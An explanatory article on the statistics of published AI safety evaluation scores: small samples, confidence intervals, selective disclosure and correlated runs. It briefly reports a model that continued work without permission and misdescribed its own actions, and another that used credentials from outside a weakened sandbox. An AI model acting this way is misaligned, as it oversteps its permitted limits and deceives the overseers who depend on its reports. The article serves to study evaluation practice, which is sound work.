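# Small samples and selective disclosure in published AI safety evaluation scores

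## What a published safety score is and how it reaches the reader

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model does when someone asks it for harmful help, tries to trick it into breaking its rules, or gives it a task in which it could cause damage. Some measure behaviour, such as how often a model agrees to write a threatening message, and others measure dangerous capability, such as how well it troubleshoots laboratory work with viruses. The public usually sees the result as a percentage in a table, and developers cite these percentages in claims about how much risk a model carries.

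Each question, prompt or task in an evaluation is an item. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, reports results for 24 models on five tests. One of these tests, SimpleSafetyTests, has 100 items, and a typical one asks how to make a bomb. A refusal counts as a safe response, while an answer that starts to list the materials counts as unsafe. One attempt by a model at an item is a run. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so a model can refuse an item on one run and give a harmful answer on the next. Testers may therefore run an item many times. A grader, more often another AI model than a person, then labels each response. The violation rate is the share of scored responses that the grader judged unsafe. Most results tables break this rate down by hazard category, and one model's score in one category is a cell.

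Many developers publish the percentage of safe responses instead of the violation rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models gives a "harmless response rate" of 94.67% on single harmful requests, or a violation rate of 5.33%. Other scores depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. In one set of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. A model that resists 99% of single attempts would resist all of ten independent attempts only about 90% of the time, and a developer could fairly describe either figure as the model's robustness.

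The score also depends on the grader. Anthropic deliberately grades its harmful-request test strictly to catch more kinds of failure. Many of the responses about illegal drugs that it counted as failures discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. A grader can also fail to return a verdict. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a grader on an especially difficult set of responses, it gave usable verdicts on only 72.8% of them, mostly because it refused to judge harmful text. GPT-4o graded them all. Dropping the ungraded responses would remove some of the worst ones and make the violation rate too low.

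### Who publishes scores

Developers publish the largest share of detail, in documents called model reports, model cards or system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that several leading companies and government institutes regularly publish dangerous-capability results in this form, with little consistency in what they include. Developers normally run the tests themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house and used outside organisations for some of the rest.

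Independent testers choose their own models and tests. Kaiyom and colleagues, an academic group, selected their 24 models by performance on popular capability benchmarks, without waiting for developers to come forward. Consortia fall somewhere between the two, with several organisations agreeing on one test and offering it to many developers. Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute examined Anthropic's next model before its release in November 2026, as did the research organisation METR and the firm Frontier Design, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

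Who publishes a score affects what the reader sees. A developer can test a model that nobody outside the company knows exists. An academic group can usually test only released models, but it has less reason to hide a bad result.

### Why the tests are small and the rates matter

The size of a test depends mostly on how its items are made. The largest test that Kaiyom and colleagues used has 58,492 questions about social bias, because its designers wrote templates and filled in the names of different groups. A realistic attempt to manipulate a model over a long conversation takes more work to produce. For its test of covert influence campaigns, Anthropic had policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and a second AI model then played that user. The test has 160 conversations, 10 for each of 16 scenarios.

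Specialist knowledge is scarcer still. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge in the report on Claude Opus 4. Samples are even smaller when each item is a person working with the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's November 2026 system card, quotes results from two expert exercises with 16 participants each.

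Tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, are expensive for a different reason. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker may call the defending model up to 400 times while pursuing a single goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. Each task also needs its own isolated computer environment and a program that checks whether the attack worked. Anthropic settled on eight runs per model. But some agent tests are large. Help Net Security describes one with more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened enclosure. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the enclosure in 3.1% of them.

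Small tests are more of a worry because even a tiny failure rate produces many failures when a model is widely used. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would violate the company's harassment policy, based on replaying past ChatGPT conversations with the new model. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a Bloomberg report. As an illustration, if each user received one response a week and the forecast rate applied to all of those responses, the model would produce roughly 103,000 responses a week that violate that one policy, before any further safeguard blocked some of them.

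At such a rate, a random sample of 600 ordinary turns would contain 0.05 harassment violations on average, so about 19 samples in 20 would contain none. Testers therefore look for hard prompts. OpenAI built its main set of harmful-content tests around real conversations that its existing models had not yet handled well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A 5% violation rate on a test like this applies to those prompts and that grader, and does not mean that one user in 20 receives a harmful answer. It is mainly useful for comparing models on the same test.

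### From every possible result to the published one

Four choices determine how much of what a tester could learn about a model reaches the reader: which models to test, which tests to run, which cells to keep and which results to release.

A company produces many versions of a model during training, and selective submission means choosing which versions to test or which of the tested versions to list. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 after internal safety tests, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The model had sometimes continued with a project without asking permission and had misdescribed its own actions. Holding it back was presumably the right decision, but a table of released models omits it, so a reader who used that table to judge how often OpenAI's training produces such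 problems would miss a relevant case.

A score with the right model name may still come from a different version than the one released. For example, thezvi notes that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Scores also depend on the model's standing instructions. Fable 5.1 had a harmless rate of 94.67% with no standing instructions and 99.53% with the ones Anthropic uses on its consumer site, so the violation rate fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. Anthropic publishes both figures. A developer that published only the second would describe its own site accurately but omit how the model performs for companies that build on it without those instructions.

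Developers have just as much freedom in choosing which tests to use. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and testers had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024. A test can also have several versions. OpenAI's o3 model and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one correct answer from a list. When the test's makers later asked for every correct answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues use this case to show how the easier version may have hidden a real gain in a dangerous skill.

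The way a tester collects items can also bias a comparison. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI compares Astra with earlier models on a fixed set of adversarial prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat past GPT models. The earlier models did worse, which OpenAI says is to be expected. To check that Astra's advantage was not due only to familiarity with the attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training.

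In July 2026 OpenAI published a table that lists seven models on a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, but gives scores for only six. GPT-5.4 scored 0.697 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910. The cell for GPT-5.5, which came between them, holds a dash with no explanation. Perhaps nobody ran the test on that model, or perhaps the run failed, but a reader cannot tell. Two months later OpenAI retired the test because recent models had come close to the maximum score. Anthropic's tables also have blanks, but a note explains that Mythos 5 has no consumer-site result because it is not available on the consumer site.

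Responses can go missing within a cell. Claude Fable 5 hands some questions about biology and cybersecurity to an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, explains that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Readers can therefore choose how to count these questions, instead of having Vals AI make that choice without telling them.

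The last choice is what to make public. Selective disclosure means publishing some results or details and withholding others, whatever the reason. Some reasons are good. Details of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon, and for such cases McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show the sensitive parts to an independent body and publish its statement. Other omissions are harder to justify on those grounds. In a 2025 comparison, Reed and colleagues found that some companies had published no model report for their flagship models. Governments also withhold information. The UK institute, then named the AI Safety Institute, once reported safety results for five models without naming any of them. Readers could learn from those results what models of the time could do, but buyers could not use them to choose a model.

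### An invented example

The data in the following table are invented, with proportions that make the effect of each choice easy to calculate. A hypothetical model answers 600 prompts in six hazard categories, with one run per prompt.

| Category | Prompts | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| B | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| C | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| D | 80 | 3 | 3.75% |
| E | 50 | 0 | 0% |
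| F | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Total | 600 | 30 | 5% |

The overall rate of 5% depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Category F accounts for one prompt in 30 but 40% of the violations. If the tester had written 200 prompts for F and 20 for A, and each category's violation rate had stayed the same, the model would have had about 134 violations and an overall rate of about 22%.

Random error is one of two things that can make the published figure misleading. It comes from which prompts happened to be in the test and how the model happened to answer them. In category E, the model had no violations. If its true violation rate on prompts of that kind were 2%, a test of 50 independent prompts would still show no violations about 36% of the time. With 500 prompts, that would happen about once in 24,000 tests. Larger tests reduce random error, and margins such as the ±0.73 percentage points that Anthropic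 reports with its 94.67% figure are estimates of how much remains.

The other is selection, and testing more prompts does not remove it. Suppose the publisher leaves out category F, perhaps because 20 prompts seem too few to rely on. The remaining table has 18 violations in 580 prompts, a rate of 3.1%. Now suppose the tester makes every category 100 times larger and finds the same rates. The full table has 3,000 violations in 60,000 prompts, or 5%, and the table without F has 1,800 in 58,000, or 3.1%. Random error is now very small, but the gap between the two figures is the same. The 3.1% only looks more trustworthy because its margin of error is narrower.

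Selection can also make a model look worse, as leaving out category A instead would raise the rate to 6.5%. It does not require bad faith, since a rule against printing small cells can remove F. A reader can roughly estimate random error from the counts in a table if the prompts are reasonably independent, but needs to know what the table leaves out to estimate the effect of selection.

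## What a small test can show about one model

In the invented table, the model gave no harmful answers to the 50 prompts in category E and 12 to the 20 prompts in category F. Both samples are small, but the 12 harmful answers in F are enough to establish a serious problem, while the clean result in E is compatible with a true rate of several percent. The true rate is the share of harmful answers the model would give over an unlimited supply of prompts of the same kind, and the rate a tester observes can differ from it.

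### The standard error of a rate

Suppose that every response has the same probability p of being a violation, and that no response affects another. Score a violation as 1 and a safe response as 0. The average score is then p. Squaring a 0 or a 1 leaves it unchanged, so the average squared score is also p, and the variance of one response is p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent responses add up, so the number of violations among n responses has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

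SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error measures how far the observed rate typically falls from the true rate over repeated tests. The tester does not know the true rate and normally uses the observed rate instead. Category B had 6 violations in 150 prompts, a rate of 4%, so its standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 150) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. Because the number of prompts is under a square root, halving the standard error would take four times as many prompts.

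Testers usually turn the standard error into an interval with the central limit theorem (CLT). According to this theorem, the average of a large number of independent results approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. A normally distributed quantity falls within 1.96 standard errors of its mean 95% of the time, which gives the familiar formula:

observed rate ± 1.96 × SE

For category B, the interval runs from 0.9% to 7.1%. The 95% describes the method, not this particular interval. If the tester repeated the test many times with new prompts, about 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually contain it is called the method's coverage.

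### Where the usual interval breaks down

In category E the observed rate is 0, so the standard error is √(0 × 1 / 50) = 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this interval means that the model certainly never gives a harmful answer in this category. Five prompts with no harmful answers would give the same interval. The interval also has zero width when every response is a violation.

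Category D had 3 violations in 80 prompts, and the formula gives an interval from −0.4% to 7.9%, although a violation rate cannot be negative. With 80 prompts, the lower end is negative whenever the tester finds one, two or three violations. Cutting the interval off at zero would not correct the upper end, which better methods put at about 10.5%.

Both failures occur because the formula uses the observed rate twice, once as the estimate and once to work out how uncertain the estimate is. When a test by chance finds unusually few violations, both the estimate and the stated uncertainty are too low. This problem especially affects safety tests because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so most observed violation rates are close to zero.

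### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate true rate instead of from the observed one. A candidate p stays in the interval if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of *its* standard errors. Writing r for the observed rate and z for 1.96, the condition is (r − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n. This is a quadratic in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

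( r + z²/2n ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The formula moves the centre of the interval from the observed rate towards 50%. When there are no violations, the interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), which for 50 prompts is 3.84/53.84, or 7.1%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its upper end is the true rate at which a count no higher than the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%. Its lower end is the true rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%. This method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, but its intervals are often wider than necessary.

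The third method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing the tester's beliefs about the rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely under the prior, then after s violations in n responses the updated belief follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution. Statisticians call this the Beta-Bernoulli model. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the distribution form a 95% credible interval. Given the prior and the data, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, which is how many readers wrongly interpret a confidence interval.

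The methods give these 95% intervals for three cells of the invented table:

| Method | E: 0 of 50 | D: 3 of 80 | F: 12 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0% to 0% | −0.4% to 7.9% | 38.5% to 81.5% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 1.3% to 10.5% | 38.7% to 78.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 7.1% | 0.8% to 10.6% | 36.1% to 80.9% |
| Beta-Bernoulli | 0.05% to 7.0% | 1.4% to 10.4% | 38.4% to 78.2% |

For category F, where the rate is far from both ends of the scale, the choice of method hardly matters. All four intervals are about 40 percentage points wide or more, so the test can't distinguish a model that fails on half of such prompts from one that fails on three-quarters. But even the lowest end of these intervals is above 36%. If the true rate were 30%, a test of 20 prompts would produce 12 or more violations only about once in 200 tries. A developer who saw this result would have good reason to hold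 the model back without further testing.

### Eighty thousand simulated tests

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how these methods perform on small tests. Because nobody knows a real model's true success rate, they simulated tests with known rates. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 datasets in all. They then computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave almost the same results.

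The CLT interval fell short of its stated coverage at all of these sizes, though the gap narrowed as the tests grew. Even with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it one and a half times as often as they should have. The bootstrap, a popular method, also fell short. It repeatedly draws new samples from the test's own results and measures how much the average varies. This doesn't help in a case like category E, because every sample drawn from 50 safe responses contains only safe responses. Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals came close to their stated coverage even on the smallest tests. Clopper-Pearson intervals covered the true rate more often than they had to, but were wider than necessary.

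The simulation drew true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which favours that method. When Bowyer and colleagues also tried true rates that did not match the prior, Bayesian coverage was generally no lower than that of the CLT and often better. The Wilson interval, which uses no prior, also did well. Later simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gave similar results. With 15 items, 95% Wilson intervals had 95.6% coverage and bootstrap intervals had 69.4%.

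For safety tests, the figure of 92.5% probably overstates the CLT interval's coverage, because it averages over true rates from 0 to 1 and the method does worst near the ends. A model with a true violation rate of 1% will produce no violations in about 37% of tests with 100 independent prompts. In those tests the CLT interval collapses to zero and misses the true rate, so its coverage is only about 63%. The Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals both reach 92% in this case, a little under their target, and Clopper-Pearson reaches 98%. When a developer wants to claim that a rate is low, an interval that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide, which is a reason to accept the extra width of Clopper-Pearson.

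The paper also has an example with real models, which uses a 20-question test from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI agents. In the test, a model must spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, each of which types one letter. Some of the CLT intervals for the models' accuracy had zero width, and others went outside the possible range. An earlier version of the paper by Bowyer and colleagues names GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B as models whose intervals went outside that range. With 20 questions, the CLT interval goes below zero if a model gets one, two or three answers right, and above 100% if it gets the same number wrong. A model that got all 20 right would have a Wilson interval from 84% to 100%. The CLT intervals had the same problems on a set of 15 competition mathematics questions.

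Bowyer and colleagues do not object to the CLT on tests with thousands of independent items. They decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe, because that depends on the situation and is hard to know in advance. They argue that the alternatives take a line or two of code, do no worse on large tests and do much better on small ones. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a framework for running large evaluations, already computes Wilson intervals for rates because they work better near 0 and 1.

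The Bayesian option carries a risk when the publisher has an interest in the result. A developer could choose a prior that makes low violation rates likely, perhaps based on earlier models, and get a narrower interval from the same data. That might be reasonable, but the interval would then partly reflect the developer's confidence in its own training. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the uniform prior, which avoids this.

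### Error bars on charts

Most readers meet these quantities as error bars on a chart, which often show one standard error on either side of the score. In large samples, such a bar contains the true rate about 68% of the time. Ian Arawjo, who studies AI evaluation at the Université de Montréal, argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that readers tend to treat the bar as close to certain to contain it. Arawjo gives the example of a chart on which GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner because its bar does not overlap the others. Roughly doubling the bars to show 95% intervals makes them overlap.

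Whether error bars show one standard error or a 95% interval changes what it means when they touch. Suppose two models' scores have equal standard errors. If their one-standard-error bars just touch, the scores are two standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, so the gap is only 1.41 standard errors of the difference. Two equally safe models would show a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If 95% bars just touch, the figure is about 0.6%. Readers who treat a slight overlap of 95% bars as proof of no difference are therefore too cautious, but for safety that seems better than being too quick to see a difference.

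One-standard-error bars are even worse on small tests. When the model with a true violation rate of 1% is tested on 100 prompts, the bar contains the true rate only about 55% of the time. Category E's bar has no length, so a reader could mistake that cell for the most precise one on the chart.

Error margins are often unlabelled too. Arawjo found that Scale AI printed scores with a "±" without explaining it, and that Anthropic said some bars came from a bootstrap but not whether they showed standard errors or confidence intervals. METR was the only publisher he found that drew and labelled 95% intervals, but its bars were faint enough to miss. Because readers tend to treat the end of a bar as a sharp cutoff, he suggests using bands that are solid across the 95% interval and fade out towards the 99.9% interval. Labelling the method and confidence level would fix most of the problem and take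 almost no effort.

### What a clean result can support

When a test finds no violations, the main thing a reader wants to know is how high the true rate could still be. If each response has a probability p of being a violation, the probability of n safe responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

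For category E, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. Any true rate above 5.8% would have produced a clean result less than one time in 20. The bound is lower than the 7.1% in the table of intervals because it is one-sided, with the whole 5% allowance for error at the upper end. This makes sense when the only concern is that the rate might be too high.

A simpler version comes from taking logarithms, which turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It errs slightly on the cautious side, and noticeably so for very small tests:

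| Items, all with safe responses | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% | 75% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

A model that refused all 100 items of SimpleSafetyTests could still fail on up to 3% of prompts like them. In Anthropic's test of covert influence campaigns, a model that passed all 10 conversations of one scenario could still fail in up to 26% of conversations like them.

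The rule can also be used to calculate how large a test has to be. A tester needs 2,995 independent responses without a violation to support a claim that the violation rate is below 0.1%. With one violation, the requirement rises to about 4,700 responses, and with two, to about 6,300. A tester sampling ordinary conversations would need almost 35,000 turns without harassment to show that it was no more common than the 8.6 in 100,000 turns that OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.6.

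A violation rate of 0.1% of responses is also the limit for Excellent, the top grade on AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent, overall and in each of 12 hazard categories. The official test has 1,000 prompts per hazard, or 12,000 in total.

With 1,000 prompts in a hazard category, a model can have one violation and still meet the 0.1% bar. Even a test with no violations only supports a true rate below 0.30%, three times the bar. A model with a true rate of 0.2% would have at most one violation, and so meet the bar, in about 41% of tests. A model with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would have two or more violations, and miss the grade, in about 26%. The grade accurately describes the observed score, but many buyers will probably read it as a claim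 about the model. Supporting that claim for a single hazard would take a test about three times as large.

The overall grade is better supported because it uses 12,000 prompts. A model can have up to 12 violations and stay at or below 0.1%, and six or fewer would support a true rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. These counts are from 2025. MLCommons has since revised its standard for judging responses, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses version 1.4.

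All of this assumes that the grader makes no mistakes. In AILuminate the grader is a group of AI models that labels the responses, and Ghosh and colleagues consider its errors the largest source of uncertainty in the scores. They tuned the grader to miss as few violations as possible, so it often flags safe responses as unsafe. If, for illustration, it wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe responses, a model that never gave a harmful answer would have two recorded violations per 1,000 prompts on average, and would miss the top grade in a hazard category about 59% of the time. More prompts would not help, because the false alarms would grow in proportion. At rates this low, a tester needs people to check the flagged responses and a sample of those that the grader passed.

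### How many items real reports use

Reports on dangerous capabilities rest on much smaller numbers. In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave results for five kinds of hacking challenge, in which a model has to find and exploit a flaw to recover a hidden piece of text. The model got up to 30 attempts at each challenge. The Wilson intervals in the table treat the items as a random sample of similar ones:

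| Test | Claude Opus 4's result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 12 of 15 | 55% to 93% |
| Cryptography | 8 of 22 | 20% to 57% |
| Taking over insecure programs | 5 of 9 | 27% to 81% |
| Reverse engineering | 4 of 8 | 22% to 79% |
| Networks | 2 of 4 | 15% to 85% |
| Bioweapons knowledge | 17 of 33 | 35% to 67% |

The network result is compatible with any success rate from one in six to five in six. This is the widest interval in the table, and Anthropic treats network challenges as among its most important indicators of catastrophic risk. The report also splits the categories by difficulty, which leaves even fewer challenges in each group. Opus 4 solved neither of the two hard web challenges, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 78%.

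Other developers' tests were similar in size. Anthropic's trial of whether Claude helps people plan to acquire bioweapons had 8 to 10 participants per group, according to *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the institute lists 13 hacking challenges made in-house, 13 from a commercial training site, 3 tasks in spotting software flaws and 50 newer challenges. OpenAI's o3 was tested on 100 challenges across three levels of difficulty, but on only two scenarios in which it had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. Later in 2025, the institute counted 23 private challenges for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and five simulated-network scenarios for GPT-5.

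Small counts remained common in 2026, as the 16-person expert exercises for Mythos 5.2 show. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026), a study from outside the companies, tested whether an AI system wrongly tells people they are safe during an official weather alert. It had 117 cases, and most types of hazard had fewer than 10. The author, who had also built the system, labelled the responses alone. A revised labelling scheme, written after a first pass through the data, lowered the system's rate of false reassurance from 9.1% to 0.0%. A confidence interval would not have shown this effect. Even if all 69 cases with a real alert had no false reassurance, the interval's upper bound would be about 4.2%, and the change in labelling moved the result by about twice that. Readers can make this comparison because the study discloses these limits.

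Developers can run much larger tests by reusing existing tasks. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group. If some kind of misbehaviour never appeared in that many independent tasks, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1 in 18,000. Such a replay can bound the rate of rare failures in everyday work, but it provides little evidence about bioweapons risks because hardly any ordinary task involves bioweapons.

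### When a small test is enough

A small test can be enough to support a decision when the score is far from the threshold that would change it. For example, Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 bioweapons questions and would have been concerned if the model had matched or beaten experts on at least 27 of them (82%). It did so on 17, and the upper end of its interval was 67%. Any score up to 22 would have given an interval that excluded the threshold. A score of 23 to 26 would also have been below the threshold, but the test would have been too small to show that the model's true ability was. According to the report, two earlier models scored 18. A difference of one question is no evidence that Opus 4 knew less, especially as Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

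Small tests are also useful for finding out whether a model can do something at all, because one success is enough to show that it can. One of the network challenges that Opus 4 solved was the first that any Claude model had completed without special assistance. That success showed the model could do it, despite the wide interval around its score of 2 of 4. Anthropic used the same reasoning in a test of whether models could design DNA that would both assemble into a dangerous virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening. The test covered 10 pathogens, and full success with just one would have crossed the threshold.

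This reasoning does not work as well for failures. No model fully succeeded with any of the 10 pathogens. If those pathogens were a random sample of possible targets, the upper bound on the success rate would be 26%. A model able to solve one in five network challenges would still fail all four about 41% of the time. A few hard tasks can show that a dangerous ability exists, but it takes many more to show that one is absent. Developers mostly use these tests to show absence, to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

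Testers can partly make up for a small sample by testing skills that any serious attacker would need. Anthropic argues that a model that cannot break into insecure programs is unlikely to carry out attacks alone or to help experts much. If that is right, consistent failure on fairly easy challenges is more informative than failure on a few very hard ones, because a dangerous model would be expected to solve nearly all the easy ones. A model that solves 80% of such challenges would fail five in a row only about once in 3,000 tries. The argument then depends on whether the skill is necessary and whether the testers brought out the model's full ability.

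The other argument for small tests is quality. Anthropic had experts build hacking challenges that were harder than public ones and closer to real attacks. Bowyer and colleagues point out that specialised tests also tend to have better answer keys and are less likely to leak into training data. The alternative is often a larger set of easier questions, and a precise score on those may not measure what evaluators need to know. Opus 4's predecessor had already beaten the average expert on a virology test that several companies share, so Anthropic regarded that test as saturated. Another thousand questions of the same difficulty would have narrowed the interval around the score without making the result more useful.

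Careful selection can make a small test more precise than a random sample of the same size. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) describes how to choose 100 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with more than 10,000 questions, so that each represents a group that models tend to get right or wrong together. The resulting estimates of a model's accuracy on the full test were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. For a model that gets 70% right, estimates from 100 randomly chosen questions would be off by about 3.7 points on average. But the method relies on patterns in how other models have answered, so it can be inaccurate for an unusual model, such as one specialised in a single field. It also estimates only an average over existing questions. A tester looking for a rare kind of harmful answer has no full set of results to select from, and a new model may well fail in ways that earlier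 ones did not.

The intervals are also harder to interpret because experts chose the items. The calculation assumes that the items were drawn at random from a larger population, but an expert who writes four network challenges is trying to cover the important cases, and there is no list of all possible challenges to draw from. The interval for 2 of 4 is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, because it shows how much the result could vary even if the challenges were a fair sample.

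Treating agreement among a few people as proof is the weakest use of a small sample. For Opus 4, Anthropic asked four of its researchers whether the model could completely replace a junior researcher, and all four said no. The company had decided in advance that it would be concerned if half of the participants said yes, or if their median estimate of the productivity gain reached a factor of three. For those four people, 0 of 4 is clearly below the one-half threshold. The result is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's researchers in general, because if exactly half of them believed that the model could do the job, four chosen at random would all say no about 6% of the time.

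## Repeated runs, related questions and comparisons between models

The formulas for small tests assume that responses are independent. Many safety tests break this assumption because testers run the same scenario several times or write several questions about one topic. Suppose a tester writes 25 scenarios in which an AI agent could cheat and runs a model 10 times on each, for 250 runs. A model that cheats once in a scenario will probably cheat in it again, so the first run partly predicts the second. If the model always behaved the same way in a given scenario, nine of the ten runs would add no information, and the tester would have only 25 independent observations.

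### Effective sample size

The correlation between two runs of the same scenario, ρ, measures how far one run predicts another. It is 0 if the runs of a scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always agree. Each run still has a variance of p(1 − p), but the variance of a sum of m related runs also includes a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of runs. Dividing the total by m² gives the variance of the scenario's average:

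p(1 − p)/m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first part is the variance that m independent runs would have. The second part, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, the factor by which the correlation inflates that variance. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision. With 10 runs per scenario and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 250 runs give about the same precision as 45 independent ones.

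| Runs per scenario (25 scenarios) | Total runs | Effective size, ρ = 0.1 | Effective size, ρ = 0.5 | Effective size, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 125 | 89 | 42 | 27 |
| 10 | 250 | 132 | 45 | 27 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 229 | 50 | 28 |
| No limit | No limit | 250 | 50 | 28 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario, however many runs the tester adds. With 25 scenarios and ρ = 0.5, going from 10 runs per scenario to 100 takes 2,250 more runs and adds about four effective observations. Adding five new scenarios with 10 runs each would take 50 more runs and add about nine.

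A correlation of 0.5 is plausible when violations are concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that cheats half the time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others has an overall violation rate, p, of 4%. The correlation equals the variance of the scenarios' rates divided by p(1 − p), which here is 0.0184/0.0384, or 0.48. If the tester observes 10 violations in 250 runs and treats the runs as independent, the 95% Wilson interval is 2.2% to 7.2%. With an effective sample size of 45, the interval widens to about 1.0% to 14%.

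Testers rarely know ρ in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended the clustered standard error for language model tests. It does not require ρ, and social scientists already used it widely. For each group of related responses, the tester adds up the deviations from the overall average and squares the sum. The tester then adds the squares for all the groups, takes the square root, and divides by the number of responses to get the standard error. Suppose that in the example the model cheats in exactly five of the ten runs in each of the two bad scenarios. The average is 0.4 violations per scenario, so these two are each 4.6 above it and the other 23 are each 0.4 below. The squares add up to 46, so the standard error is (√46)/250, or 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.2 from the ordinary formula.

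The same problem arises when the items differ but are related. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, a plain-language account of Miller's paper, recommends clustering on the unit the testers sampled, such as the passage in a reading test with several questions per passage. In a safety test the unit might be a scenario, a topic or a template. The 58,492 social-bias questions in HELM Safety came from filling names into templates, so they probably carry much less information than the same number of independent questions would.

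*Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who pointed out that even "sample size" is ambiguous for a science test with three topics, 150 questions, 10 samples per question and one trained model. Which unit to count depends on what the tester wants to generalise to. A buyer choosing a particular model doesn't need to know how a second training run would have turned out, but someone judging the developer's training method does.

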